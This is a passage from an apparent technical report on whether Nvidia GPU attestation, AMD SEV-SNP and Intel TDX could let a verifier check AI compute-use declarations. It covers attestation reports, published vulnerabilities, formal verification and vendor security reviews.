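Until then, the GPU does not accept ordinary programs, according to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

Anyone can download the reference values. A wiki page of the IETF, the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives the public address, which also covers Nvidia's network cards and the switches that connect its GPUs. The files contain only hashes, and even the scope of a measurement can be hard to establish. One developer had to ask on Nvidia's forum, in a thread called *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

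The program can send the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) instead of comparing the values itself. Nvidia describes NRAS as a cloud service that checks the evidence against the reference values and returns a signed result. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* labels this option the most secure. That may be right for a customer who trusts Nvidia but worries about their cloud provider. A verifier who wants to depend on Nvidia as little as possible would prefer the local check, which lets them repeat the comparison and see why a GPU failed.

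The local check still relies on Nvidia for reference values and notice of revoked certificates. When someone uses Nvidia's attestation service, the company also collects their IP address and the GPU's unique identity. A government that checked a rival's chips this way would tell an American company which chips it was inspecting and when.

### What the report contains

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything that the checking software can state about a GPU. The current version has 31 entries per GPU. Most of them record whether a step of the check succeeded, for example whether a signature was valid or a file of reference values was available. The entries that matter most for a compute-use declaration are these:

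| Entry | What it records | Use in checking a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware model | The type of GPU | Gives the peak speed, H |
| Device identifier | Which individual GPU answered | Helps count the chips, N |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | Which releases are running | Selects the reference values |
| Measurement result | Whether all the hashes match | Shows that approved firmware started |
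| Secure boot | On or off | Shows whether start-up checks were active |
| Debug status | Enabled or disabled | Shows whether debugging access is open |
| Random number | Whether it matches the request | Shows that the report is new |
| Switch connections (optional) | Links between the GPU and its switches | Helps show which GPUs work together |

The list has no entry for a model, a dataset, a job, a running time or a number of operations. If all 10,000 of the company's H100s responded on the last day of the quarter, the verifier would have good evidence that at least 10,000 H100s exist and run approved firmware. But the entries would be the same whether the company had trained for 20 days, as it declared, or for 24.

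Attestation shows the GPU's security mode only indirectly. Besides full confidential computing, Nvidia offers a developer mode that keeps the encryption but opens the chip to performance tools. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists developer mode as one possible reason why measurements don't match the reference values.

This is a problem for anyone hoping to use the H100's operation counters as a meter. In full confidential mode, Nvidia disables the chip's performance counters because they could reveal what a customer's program is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend developer mode to anyone who needs the counters, but that mode can fail the production check that full confidential mode passes.

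Nvidia could change this, for example by letting the firmware read the counters and sign a total without revealing the details. A verifier could also approve software for the confidential virtual machine that counts its own training steps. Both would need new code that someone outside Nvidia has checked, and the second would measure only work run through the approved software.

### Why the GPU's report depends on the host

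To provide confidential computing, an Nvidia GPU needs a host processor that supports confidential virtual machines, through either Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend the newer version of AMD's technology, SEV-SNP, because it also protects against attacks that alter memory.

A complete check therefore involves two reports and often two companies' services. In the arrangement Intel describes, Intel's service verifies the confidential virtual machine and Nvidia's verifies the GPU.

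The GPU's report means little if the first check is wrong. The confidential virtual machine holds the code and data before they reach the GPU and has full authority to configure the GPU. If an attacker controls the virtual machine, the GPU may still report its own firmware accurately, but the verifier no longer knows what software is sending work to the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection. They cite twelve studies that found security flaws in AMD's and Intel's versions of the technology.

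Compute-use declarations are also difficult to verify because a company that trains models in its own data centre is both the customer the system protects and the owner of the server. The company chooses the software inside the virtual machine, and the GPU executes that software's instructions. Even perfect protection from the host would not stop the company from running an undeclared job inside the protected area.

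The verifier would have to approve the contents of the virtual machine, which current practice leaves to others. In NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a server releases secret keys to a virtual machine only if the evidence from both the processor and the GPU is satisfactory. The server also needs a registered hash of the virtual machine's software, and the template makes the software provider and the platform operator responsible for that software. The operator is usually the company making the declaration. If it can register any hash, a match confirms only that the company is running the software it chose. The verifier would need to inspect the software, register the hash itself and prevent the company from replacing that hash.

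### From one GPU to a rack

The first Hopper releases protected only one GPU per virtual machine, and Gu and colleagues could not test more than one on their server. Nvidia first addressed this limit with a mode called Protected PCIe, named after the connection between the host and the GPUs. It lets one confidential virtual machine control all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them. Nvidia measures both the GPUs and the switches during attestation.

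Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the host and the GPUs, but Nvidia left NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted for speed. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who intercepted traffic on those links might read or change it. The risk is greater when the declaring party keeps the server in its own building.

Blackwell closes this gap, although the software came later than the announcement. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode with encrypted NVLink for up to eight GPUs, but Nvidia's (2025) release notes from that month listed only single-GPU protection for the B200. In a thread on the company's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a developer was told that the feature would arrive in a later release, and another user later reported that eight protected B200s were working. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its container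 software now list the B200 in both single-GPU and multi-GPU configurations, and Nvidia claims the same eight-GPU protection for the B300.

| Hardware | GPUs in one protected system | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 1 | Not applicable |
| H100, H200 in Protected PCIe mode | 8 | Not encrypted |
| B200, B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, according to Nvidia | Protected, according to Nvidia |

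The extra encryption slows training more than inference. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* compares the same eight-GPU server with protection switched on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its speed, while training lost 10–13%, entirely because the GPUs had to encrypt the results they exchanged. The test comes from Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. It measured only speed, not attestation, and assumed that the protection was secure.

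The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 GPUs in one rack. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* (2026) reported that it was in production. Nvidia calls it the first protected environment to cover a whole rack and, in *Confidential AI Solutions*, promises speeds close to those of unencrypted work. But the security study by Gu and colleagues used an H100 and the speed test used B200s, so neither is evidence about Rubin.

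Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing vendor, also lists a "bare metal" mode for Nvidia racks, in which the customer's software runs directly on the machine instead of in a confidential virtual machine. Customers would have to build and secure the whole operating system themselves. If the mode works as the vendor describes, a verifier would have to examine even more of the declaring party's software.

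A frontier training run has to span many protected systems, because even a full rack would take too long to complete one. At the H100 speed used earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, eight GPUs would take 99 years to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, and 72 would take 11 years. A rack of 72 GPUs ten times as fast would still take more than a year. The company's 10,000 H100s would fill 1,250 eight-GPU servers, each with its own virtual machine, host report and set of GPU reports.

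Data travelling between those servers leaves the protected area, so software inside the virtual machines has to encrypt it. The verifier also faces the earlier problem of showing that no unapproved machine joined the run. Nvidia's claims identify the GPUs and can show their connections to switches, but they don't identify a job shared by several servers. A protocol such as the one Baker and colleagues propose would have to record that.

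### What outsiders can audit

Nvidia now publishes more of its software than it used to, but not the parts that the rest depends on. Gu and colleagues list closed components, missing specifications and the system's complexity as the main obstacles to studying it.

| Part of the system | What an outsider can get |
|---|---|
| Driver code that runs in the operating system's kernel | Source code |
| Nvidia's attestation tools | Source code |
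| CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU | Program files without the source |
| GSP firmware | Signed program files without the source |
| Read-only memory and circuits | High-level descriptions and patents |
| Control registers | A few names and partial descriptions |
| Reference values | Signed hashes |

The lack of a public specification limits audits of the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations through which software configures it. Confidential mode is meant to hide most of these registers from the host. Gu and colleagues read the entire 16-megabyte register area of an H100, about 4.2 million locations. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, which suggests that the protection works broadly as Nvidia claims. But 1,042 still returned other values. The researchers could not tell what most of these do or whether they are harmless, and asked Nvidia to explain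 them.

The researchers also examined six routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the routes they could inspect, the GPU encrypted most of the important contents, but the host could still see some information about timing and coordination. In a few places, the host might also be able to interfere with the order of operations. The researchers reported these weaknesses to Nvidia. For a compute-use declaration, the possible interference matters more than the leaks, because the verifier needs the record of the work to be correct.

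The sixth route, used by CUDA, carries the training data, the model's weights and the instructions for the computation. A verifier would most want to understand this route. Because its main software is closed-source, Gu and colleagues could observe which keys it used but could not confirm how it protected the data. They marked its security as unknown and offered an informed guess about the design.

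Nvidia also controls nearly every key and value in the check. It signs the firmware, certifies the GPUs, publishes and signs the reference values, and decides which certificates to revoke. If Nvidia signed firmware that gave false measurements and published matching reference values, the GPU would pass both the local and the remote check. These studies contain no evidence that Nvidia has done so, but a valid report cannot rule it out, and a state that distrusts American suppliers would have little reason to accept the report.

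Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with using AI chips for verification. They call for dedicated security hardware with open-source, heavily vetted designs. This hardware would resemble open roots of trust such as Caliptra and OpenTitan. They also call for a way to scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the design files. Nvidia would have to show an auditor its design files for this comparison, but would not have to publish them.

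The owner's physical access is a separate weakness. Nertney and Mandakolathur say confidential computing should resist basic physical attacks, such as a device that records traffic between the processor and the GPU. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks, which a verifier would have to expect from a determined state.

### Other makers' accelerators

Researchers have designed hardware attestation for other accelerators. Gu and colleagues cite work on intelligence processing units, a type of AI chip, and on neural processing units, and note that researchers can generally customise such hardware more freely than Nvidia's. Graviton, an early proposal for GPUs, required changes to the chip's command processor. Its designers could test it only by emulation because Nvidia's GPUs are proprietary.

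SAGE, a research system from 2023, uses a protected program on an Intel processor to check the software on a GPU that has no attestation hardware of its own. The verifier then relies on Intel instead of Nvidia for the root of trust, which could help if it trusts Intel more.

Cloud providers can also build Nvidia's reports into their own services. Google Cloud has a standard format for reports from single GPUs, Hopper servers in Protected PCIe mode and the newer multi-GPU mode. A standard format makes the evidence easier to collect across a large fleet, but the reports Google passes on still rely on Nvidia's keys and reference values.

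## AMD's security processor and the setup of protected memory

An Nvidia GPU takes its instructions from a confidential virtual machine. On servers with AMD processors, SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) protects that virtual machine. AMD designed it to protect against a hostile hypervisor, the software that runs a server's virtual machines. This suits compute-use declarations because the declaring party controls the hypervisor.

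*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the design in detail. All three work at Confidential.ai, the company that ran the speed test on Nvidia's B200s. AMD calls its security co-processor the AMD Secure Processor, formerly the Platform Security Processor. Besides starting the chip and signing reports, it generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and loads the key into the memory controller. The controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back.

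AMD added the protections in stages. The first version of SEV encrypted memory, but the hypervisor could still read the processor's registers whenever a virtual machine paused. The next version, SEV-ES, encrypted the registers too. Neither version stopped the hypervisor from tampering with the encrypted memory.

Suppose the verifier's approved software keeps a running count of training days in the virtual machine's memory. On day 20, the hypervisor copies the encrypted page that holds the count. On day 24, it puts the copy back. The key and the address haven't changed, so the page decrypts normally and the count returns to 20.

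SEV-SNP should prevent this. However, according to Asad and colleagues, AMD's threat model (the list of attacks the design should withstand) excludes invasive physical attacks, such as tapping the memory bus, because AMD trusts whoever hosts the machine not to attempt them. In a cloud data centre, the host usually runs the hypervisor as well. A verifier who distrusts the declaring party's software has no good reason to trust its technicians with the hardware.

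### The Reverse Map Table

SEV-SNP uses a central table called the Reverse Map Table to prevent the substitution. A server divides its memory into pages, usually of 4 KB, and the table has one 16-byte entry for each 4 KB page.

A virtual machine uses its own set of memory addresses, and the hypervisor decides which physical page lies behind each one. The hypervisor needs this power to share out the machine's memory, but it could also use it to swap pages without the virtual machine's knowledge. The table therefore records the same pairing in reverse, from the physical page back to the address where the page should appear. These are the main parts of an entry:

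| Part of the entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| Owner | Whether the page belongs to the hypervisor, a particular virtual machine or the co-processor's firmware |
| Address | Where the page should appear in the virtual machine's memory |
| Validated | Whether the virtual machine has accepted the page |
| Immutable | Whether the page is locked for a firmware operation |
| Permissions | What software at each privilege level in the virtual machine may do with the page |

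When a virtual machine reads or writes its private memory, the processor finds the physical page the address leads to. It then looks up the page's entry and checks the owner, the address, the validated mark and the permissions against the request. If any of them doesn't match, the virtual machine receives an error. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (Kariuki, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains that only a page's owner may write to it. The hypervisor can still read the page but sees only encrypted data.

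In the example, the hypervisor can no longer put the old page back, because the virtual machine owns that page. It could try to place the copy in another physical page and redirect the virtual machine there, but it would have to assign the new page in the table. The instruction that assigns a page always clears its validated mark, which only the virtual machine can set. The virtual machine would then receive an error for an address it had already accepted, and should shut down.

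The last step depends on the software in the virtual machine. Asad and colleagues warn that if this software accepts the same address twice, the hypervisor can switch between the two pages at will. An auditor therefore has to examine how the virtual machine's operating system handles these errors, as well as AMD's hardware and firmware.

The table takes up a small fraction of the memory it protects, but it is large in absolute terms. For a server with 1 TB of memory:

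1 TB ÷ 4 KB = 2^40 ÷ 2^12 = 2^28 entries, or about 268 million

2^28 entries × 16 bytes = 2^32 bytes = 4 GB

The table therefore takes up about 0.4% of the memory. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* puts the table's size at 16 GB on modern servers, which corresponds to 4 TB of memory.

### Filling the table at start-up

A table of this size does not fit inside the processor, so AMD keeps it in ordinary memory. The table includes entries for the pages that hold it, and these entries prevent the hypervisor from writing to those pages. But the entries have no effect until they are filled in, so they cannot protect the table before then, a problem that *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) calls a Catch-22.

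AMD has the co-processor set up the table. According to the *RMPocalypse* project's website (2025), setup begins when the hypervisor asks to switch on SEV-SNP. The co-processor puts temporary barriers around the memory reserved for the table to block access from the main cores, and writes the first entries. The barriers are then removed, and the table's own checks take over.

For this to work, the co-processor has to run the right code, its writes have to reach the right place, and the barriers have to keep everything else out. That depends on six parts of the machine:

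| Part | What the setup needs from it |
|---|---|
| Boot ROM | To check and load the co-processor's first updatable firmware |
| Co-processor firmware | To check the hypervisor's settings, raise the barriers and fill the table |
| Platform start-up code | To configure the chip correctly before the operating system starts |
| Memory controller | To enforce the barriers |
| On-chip interconnect | To carry the co-processor's writes to the right place in memory |
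| Microcode | To make the main cores carry out their instructions as AMD specifies |

The *AMD GPZ Technical Report* (2022), from a Google review of the co-processor, describes the order in which the first few components start. The boot ROM checks and loads a bootloader from outside the chip. The bootloader checks the first start-up code for the main cores and then releases them. It also waits for SEV commands, which a separate application on the co-processor carries out. AMD can also update microcode, the low-level code inside the main cores, and has already had to fix a flaw related to it. Google researchers reported the flaw, which affected all three versions of SEV.

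Schlüter and Shinde, who work at ETH Zurich, showed in 2025 that a privileged host could undermine the setup of protected memory on every processor generation with SEV-SNP, from Zen 3 to Zen 5 (CVE-2025-0033 in the public catalogue of security flaws). *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a related weakness in how the co-processor depends on the interconnect. AMD credits the three researchers with reporting CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972.

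The first flaw received a severity score of 6.0 out of 10, and AMD says it could cause a loss of memory integrity. The researchers consider it more serious, and SecurityWeek quotes them listing false attestation among the consequences. An attestation report that could be faked would be worthless as evidence for a compute-use declaration.

The risk also depends on who runs the server. Microsoft told its customers that the flaw was less likely to be exploited in its cloud because it strictly limits and logs administrators' access. But a declaring party appoints its own administrators and keeps its own logs, so such controls give the verifier no protection.

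Other problems have appeared in the same step. In a February bulletin, AMD (2026) listed a minor flaw, with a score of 1.8, in functions related to the table's initialisation.

### How a verifier can see the fixes

AMD sends fixes to server manufacturers, who build them into updates for the owner to install. *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, dates AMD's bulletin on CVE-2025-0033 to 13 October 2025 and lists the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series as affected. The *Security Center* page (2025) of another manufacturer, MiTAC Computing, repeats AMD's statement that it had reproduced the problem and released mitigations. The company making the declaration installs the updates itself, so the verifier needs evidence that it has done so.

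Part of that evidence is in the attestation report, which lists version numbers for the co-processor's bootloader and operating system, the SNP firmware and the microcode. Newer processors add a fifth number. The report gives the current versions, the versions at the virtual machine's launch, the versions used to derive the signing key and the oldest versions to which the host can return. The verifier sets a minimum and rejects anything older.

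As on Nvidia's GPUs, the attestation key depends on both the firmware and secrets fused into the chip, so a machine with old firmware cannot attest to running a newer version. AMD issues a separate certificate for each key.

A processor can run newer firmware without a particular mitigation being active, so version 5 of the report format adds two sets of mitigation bits, one for when the virtual machine launched and one for when the report was made. Other flags describe the platform, including one that confirms the firmware checked at start-up whether different addresses lead to the same memory. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* links another flag to the fix for an attack that needs physical access. AMD provided the fix although it considers the attack outside its threat model.

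AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) shows how a verifier can use these values. The bulletin covers CVE-2025-54510, a separate but related flaw, and lists what a report from an updated machine should contain:

| Processors | Generation | Minimum SNP firmware value | Mitigation bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | Zen 3 | 29 | 4 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | Zen 4 | 28 | None listed |
| EPYC 9005 | Zen 5 | 5 | None listed |

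If a Zen 4 server reports a value of 27, the verifier knows the server lacks the fix. It is unclear which products are affected, because the bulletin's description mentions only some Zen 5 products while its table also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4.

A verifier has less information about the two interconnect flaws. AMD's May bulletin (AMD, 2026) lists updated start-up packages as the fix. CVE-2025-61971 affects all four processor series, while CVE-2025-61972 affects the 8004, 9004 and 9005. AMD scores CVE-2025-61972 at 8.5 because it could let an administrator run their own code on the co-processor that signs the reports. The bulletin originally listed mitigation bits and firmware values for attestation, but AMD removed them on 24 September 2026 without giving a reason in the revision note.

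The fixes for CVE-2025-54510 appear to come in the same packages, with the same release dates. A report that meets the April values may therefore indicate that the other two fixes are present, but AMD does not confirm this. The firmware versions in the report do not include one for the platform start-up code. A verifier could ask the company which package it installed, but would be relying on the company's word.

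AMD sent these packages to manufacturers between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and published the bulletin on 12 May 2026. Advance notice gives manufacturers time to prepare updates before attackers learn of a flaw. But a verifier that collected reports in the first quarter of 2026 could not have known to check for these fixes. It would have to keep the reports and reassess them whenever AMD disclosed a new flaw.

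On some Zen 3 processors, a verifier may not be able to trust the version numbers. Asad and colleagues describe research from 2026 that extracted the secret used to derive the attestation keys. Anyone with this secret can forge reports showing any firmware version. AMD has since patched the initial weakness, but an owner who extracted the secret before installing the patch could still have it. It might be safest for a verifier to exclude the affected processors.

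### What the report leaves out

The attestation report contains no direct evidence about the Reverse Map Table, such as a hash of the table, a list of its entries or the result of a check that the co-processor filled it correctly. A verifier can infer from the firmware versions and mitigation bits that the machine has the fixes for known flaws, but not whether the table's setup succeeded on a particular day.

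The measurement of the virtual machine does not fill this gap. As the virtual machine launches, the co-processor hashes each page together with its address, type and permissions, and chains the results as in the earlier toy example. This covers the initial contents and layout of one virtual machine, whereas the table covers the physical memory of the whole server. If the table is corrupt, the virtual machine's memory may not stay protected after launch, even if the measurement is correct.

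A hash of the reverse map table would be hard to use because the table's entries change whenever the hypervisor assigns memory, so there would be no fixed value to compare the hash with. AMD could instead have the security processor check the table when setup ends and report the result as a flag, as it already does for the check on memory addresses. The verifier would still rely on that processor to fill the table, check it and sign the result.

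In a typical launch, the measurement of the virtual machine covers its firmware, its operating system kernel and the initial state of the processor. It does not cover programs that the virtual machine later loads from a disk or downloads. This matters for a compute-use declaration because the company could change training software stored on a disk without changing the measurement, unless the measured software checks the disk before using it.

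On AMD processors, the owner of a virtual machine can sign an identity block that states the machine's expected measurement. If the actual measurement differs, the co-processor refuses to complete the launch. After a successful launch, the attestation report includes a hash of the owner's signing key. A verifier could hold that key and accept only reports from virtual machines whose identity blocks it had signed. This would solve a problem with Nvidia's process, which lets the company making the declaration register the hash of its own software. But the identity block is optional, so the company could still start other virtual machines without one.

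The report also has 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill with any data. Approved software could use them for the hash of a workload certificate, which would tie the certificate to a particular processor and virtual machine. The co-processor signs these bytes without checking them, so the certificate's accuracy would depend on the software that wrote it.

Reports normally also identify the processor, which would help a verifier count the 1,250 servers that hold the company's 10,000 GPUs. However, AMD lets cloud providers use a different kind of attestation key that hides which chip signed the report. A provider could then answer several requests from the same machine without the reports revealing it, so a verifier counting servers would need to insist on the key that identifies the chip. Asad and colleagues consider the two kinds of key equally good evidence that the hardware is genuine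 AMD hardware.

### Published firmware and closed parts

AMD has published source code for some of the firmware involved. The repository, *SEV FW source corresponds to Genoa SEV FW version 1.55.25*, contains the SEV firmware for Genoa, the fourth generation of AMD's EPYC server processors. In its licence, AMD states that it wants to increase transparency and offers the code "to assess", but does not accept contributions. According to IT-Online, AMD released the code so that customers could thoroughly review the technology behind their confidential virtual machines.

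Outsiders apparently cannot use this source to rebuild the firmware that AMD ships. A commenter under Phoronix's *AMD Publishes SEV Firmware As Open-Source* wrote that the release lacks some header files and build scripts and covers only one of the applications on the co-processor. Another Phoronix commenter pointed out that the licence is not open-source and that AMD's processors accept only firmware signed by AMD. Forum comments are weak evidence, but the repository contains no packaged releases that would contradict them.

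Without a reproducible build, an auditor has to take AMD's word that the source and the shipped firmware match. The signature requirement prevents the declaring party from installing its own firmware, but it also stops an auditor from running a modified version on an ordinary server, for example to record what the co-processor does while it fills the table.

The source code also covers only part of the setup, since the boot ROM and the bootloader run before it. The *AMD Platform Security Processor (PSP) Firmware Integration Guide*, from the open-source firmware project coreboot, refers readers to AMD documents under non-disclosure agreements for further details of the co-processor's firmware. An auditor who signed such an agreement might be unable to publish the findings or share them with a rival state.

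AMD is also developing openSIL, an open-source replacement for AGESA, its closed platform start-up code. In *AMI Aptio Community Edition Support for AMD openSIL*, Wheeler announced that firmware from his company, AMI, could use openSIL to start a Genoa reference board. AMD makes such boards for its customers' engineers, so this does not show that servers on sale use openSIL. The attestation report does not identify which start-up code a server used, so a verifier would need separate evidence.

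Some of the hardware's behaviour is undocumented or differs from the documentation. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* concerns an undocumented configuration bit that the hypervisor should not have been able to change. *Fabricked* (2026) found in experiments that the interconnect did not behave as AMD's documentation suggested. An auditor who had read all the firmware and checked it against that documentation could have reached the wrong conclusion about the table's protection.

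Publishing the code still lets anyone look for mistakes without first extracting the firmware from a chip and reconstructing how it works. Rival states can also each appoint their own experts to read it, which they could not do if AMD chose the reviewers.

But AMD released the source code for Genoa only after it had sold three earlier EPYC generations. By then, IT-Online notes, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were offering confidential virtual machines based on SEV. Outside researchers had already found serious flaws without that code, publishing attacks on earlier versions of SEV in 2018, 2020 and 2021.

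The ETH Zurich findings came after the release, but how much the source code contributed to them is unclear. The interconnect flaws were partly in hardware, so reading the firmware would not have been enough to find them. The release probably makes an audit cheaper, but an auditor would still need to test real processors and obtain the closed parts from AMD. The licence for the Genoa source also does not cover the Zen 3 and Zen 5 processors that many declaring parties may own.

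Intel gives much of this work to a software module that runs on the main processor, so an auditor of Intel's system would start with different code.

### What formal verification proved

Neither reading nor testing source code covers every possible sequence of events. In *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*, Weerasena, Das and Mishra (2026) tried to prove mathematically that AMD's design follows its security rules. Das works at AMD, and the other two are at the University of Florida.

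The researchers wrote a simplified model of SEV, including the additions in SEV-ES and SEV-SNP, in about 1,360 lines of code. It represents the virtual machines, their keys, page ownership and the commands that change them. They then used a solver, a program that searches for values that would break a rule. If no such values exist, the rule holds for everything the model covers.

In one test, the model assigns a page to virtual machine number 42. The solver then checks every other possible number, where ordinary testing could try only some, and finds none that also counts as the page's owner. This is unsurprising because the model records one owner for each page.

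All 14 confidentiality rules and all 7 integrity rules held. One rule allows only the assigned virtual machine to access a page, and another prevents a page from moving to a different virtual machine after validation. These results are evidence that the Reverse Map Table's logic works correctly once the table is in place.

Weerasena and colleagues do not cover the step that the ETH Zurich researchers undermined. They assume that a trusted cloud provider has already prepared the platform correctly, and the commands they list for the model do not include the one that fills the table. They justify the assumption by noting that providers prepare a platform rarely and with special privileges. But when a compute-use declaration is being verified, the party with those privileges is the one being checked.

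The model is also based on AMD's public specifications and reference implementations, not on the firmware and circuits in a finished processor. If the interconnect behaves differently from its documentation, the proof remains valid for the model but may not apply to the chip. The researchers also appear to make at least one mistake in describing the design. They write that the hypervisor must validate a page before a virtual machine can use it, but Asad and colleagues and Kariuki and colleagues both say the virtual machine does this. An auditor would want to check whether the model has the same error.

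One rule failed, as the researchers expected. It required that a virtual machine that is ready to run eventually makes progress. The hypervisor can always withhold processor time, so a declaring party can stop the verifier's software at any moment without breaking SEV-SNP. Stopping it would leave unexplained hours in the accounts.

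## Intel's TDX module and the reviews it has had

Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) is Intel's counterpart to AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel first offered it on some of its fourth-generation Xeon processors. The main difference is where the trusted software runs. AMD's runs mostly on a separate co-processor, while Intel's is a signed program called the TDX module that runs on the server's main cores.

The cores switch into a special mode to run the module, which occupies a reserved part of memory that the operating system and the hypervisor cannot access. The hypervisor has to call the module to create a confidential virtual machine or give it more memory. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes the module as essentially a second hypervisor between the virtual machine and the server's own hypervisor.

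This design makes part of the auditor's work easier, because the module is written in C, a common programming language, for a familiar type of processor. But the module shares its cores with software that the declaring party controls, and many of the processor's settings can affect it. Aktas and colleagues at Google looked for the settings that matter to TDX and acknowledge that there were too many to search completely.

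### How TDX starts

Intel assumes that the server's BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, may be malicious. This suits compute-use declarations because the declaring party chooses the BIOS. However, the BIOS sets up the memory, so Intel needs a way to check the result. Aktas and colleagues describe the following sequence:

1. The BIOS configures the memory and loads an update to the processor's microcode. The update contains a program called MCHECK.
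2. MCHECK checks the configuration. For example, it confirms that no two addresses lead to the same physical memory, and that memory encryption and error correction are set up properly. It also creates a temporary secret key for use in attestation.
3. The operating system starts a first loader, signed by Intel. This runs inside the processor's cache while the other cores sit idle, and installs a second loader in the reserved memory.
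4. The second loader copies the TDX module and a manifest into the reserved memory, where the hypervisor can no longer change them. It then checks Intel's signature on the manifest and confirms that the module's hash matches the one listed there before installing the module.
5. The hypervisor tells the module which memory it may use. The module builds a table of the owner and type of each page, and can then create confidential virtual machines.

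The table is Intel's counterpart to AMD's Reverse Map Table. AMD's co-processor has to fill its table before the table can protect itself, but Intel's module is already running in reserved memory when it builds its table, and the processor encrypts that table with a key the hypervisor cannot use. The difficulty for Intel comes earlier, when the BIOS sets the boundaries of the reserved memory. The later steps depend on MCHECK to detect incorrect boundaries, so a flaw in MCHECK could compromise the whole sequence.

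Aktas and colleagues found a mistake in how the pre-release code built the table, which could have let a malicious hypervisor create overlapping entries. Intel already knew about the mistake and corrected it.

An owner might also try to start TDX with an old loader that has known flaws. Intel keeps no permanent list of withdrawn loaders, so the old one will still run, but the processor records the oldest version of the first loader that has run since the last restart. If the owner runs version 3 and then version 5 without restarting, the attestation evidence will show version 3.

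### From report to quote

When software in the confidential virtual machine requests a report, the module collects the measurements. The processor then adds an authentication code calculated with the temporary key that MCHECK created. Only the same machine can check this code, so an outside verifier cannot yet use the report.

The hypervisor then passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small program protected by Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Intel's older technology for shielding individual programs. The enclave checks the authentication code and signs the report with its attestation key. Intel calls the signed report a quote, and a verifier can use Intel's certificates to confirm that it came from a genuine Intel processor.

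On an AMD server, one co-processor both fills the page table and signs the reports. Intel splits these jobs between the TDX module and the quoting enclave, so a verifier has to trust two protected-memory technologies. These are the parts of a quote that matter most for a compute-use declaration:

| Part of the quote | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Hash of the TDX module | Which module was managing the memory |
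| Security version numbers | Whether the microcode, loader and module include the latest fixes |
| Measurements of the virtual machine | Which firmware, operating system and other software it started |
| Debug attribute | Whether the host can read and change the virtual machine's memory |
| Migration attribute | Whether the host can move the virtual machine to another server |

TDX also has registers to which a virtual machine can add measurements while it runs. Approved software could use them to record each training program before starting it. As with AMD's report, the record would be only as reliable as the software that made it, and the quote does not show how long a job ran or how much computation it took.

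A verifier needs more than a valid signature to decide whether to accept a quote, because the machine may be running old software. Intel raises a component's security version number when it fixes a flaw. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) explain that Intel can then start a process called TCB (trusted computing base) Recovery, after which attestation shows a lower security level for machines with older versions. A customer can leave the check to a service run by Intel or Google, but Swidowski and colleagues stress that the customer remains responsible for the decision. A verifier could also set its own minimum version numbers, as with AMD's reports.

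Intel can know about flaws before its ratings reflect them. After Google's researchers reported flaws in 2025, Intel released corrected modules between September and December, but it planned to start TCB Recovery only after disclosing the flaws on 10 February 2026. A verifier that relied on Intel's ratings in January 2026 would therefore have had no warning about machines without the fixes.

Quotes can also be out of date. If the owner updates the microcode while the machine is running, new quotes do not show the change until the quoting enclave restarts. Swidowski and colleagues point out that the virtual machine receives no signal for when to request another quote. For a declaration covering 90 days, the verifier would have to request quotes at regular intervals.

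### Three reviews

Google and Microsoft have reviewed TDX with Intel's help. Aktas and colleagues examined the first version before its release. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) covers version 1.5, which Swidowski and colleagues at Google reviewed again in 2025.

| | Google, TDX 1.0 | Microsoft and Intel, TDX 1.5 | Google, TDX 1.5 |
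|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| Access to source code | Both loaders and the module | Both loaders and the module | Mainly the module |
| Means of running the code | None | Emulator | Server with TDX |
| Confirmed security issues | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Further weaknesses or suggestions | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| MCHECK source code | Not reviewed | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |
| SGX quoting enclave | Not reviewed | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |

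For the first review, Intel gave Google source code and private design documents, and Intel's engineers answered questions in regular meetings. The team considered 81 possible routes of attack. The most serious problem the team confirmed was in the first loader, and Intel scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The flaw would have let untrusted code run with the loader's privileges and undermine every confidential virtual machine on the server. Before the processors went into production, Intel fixed nine of the ten issues by changing the code and dealt with the other by changing its guide for BIOS developers.

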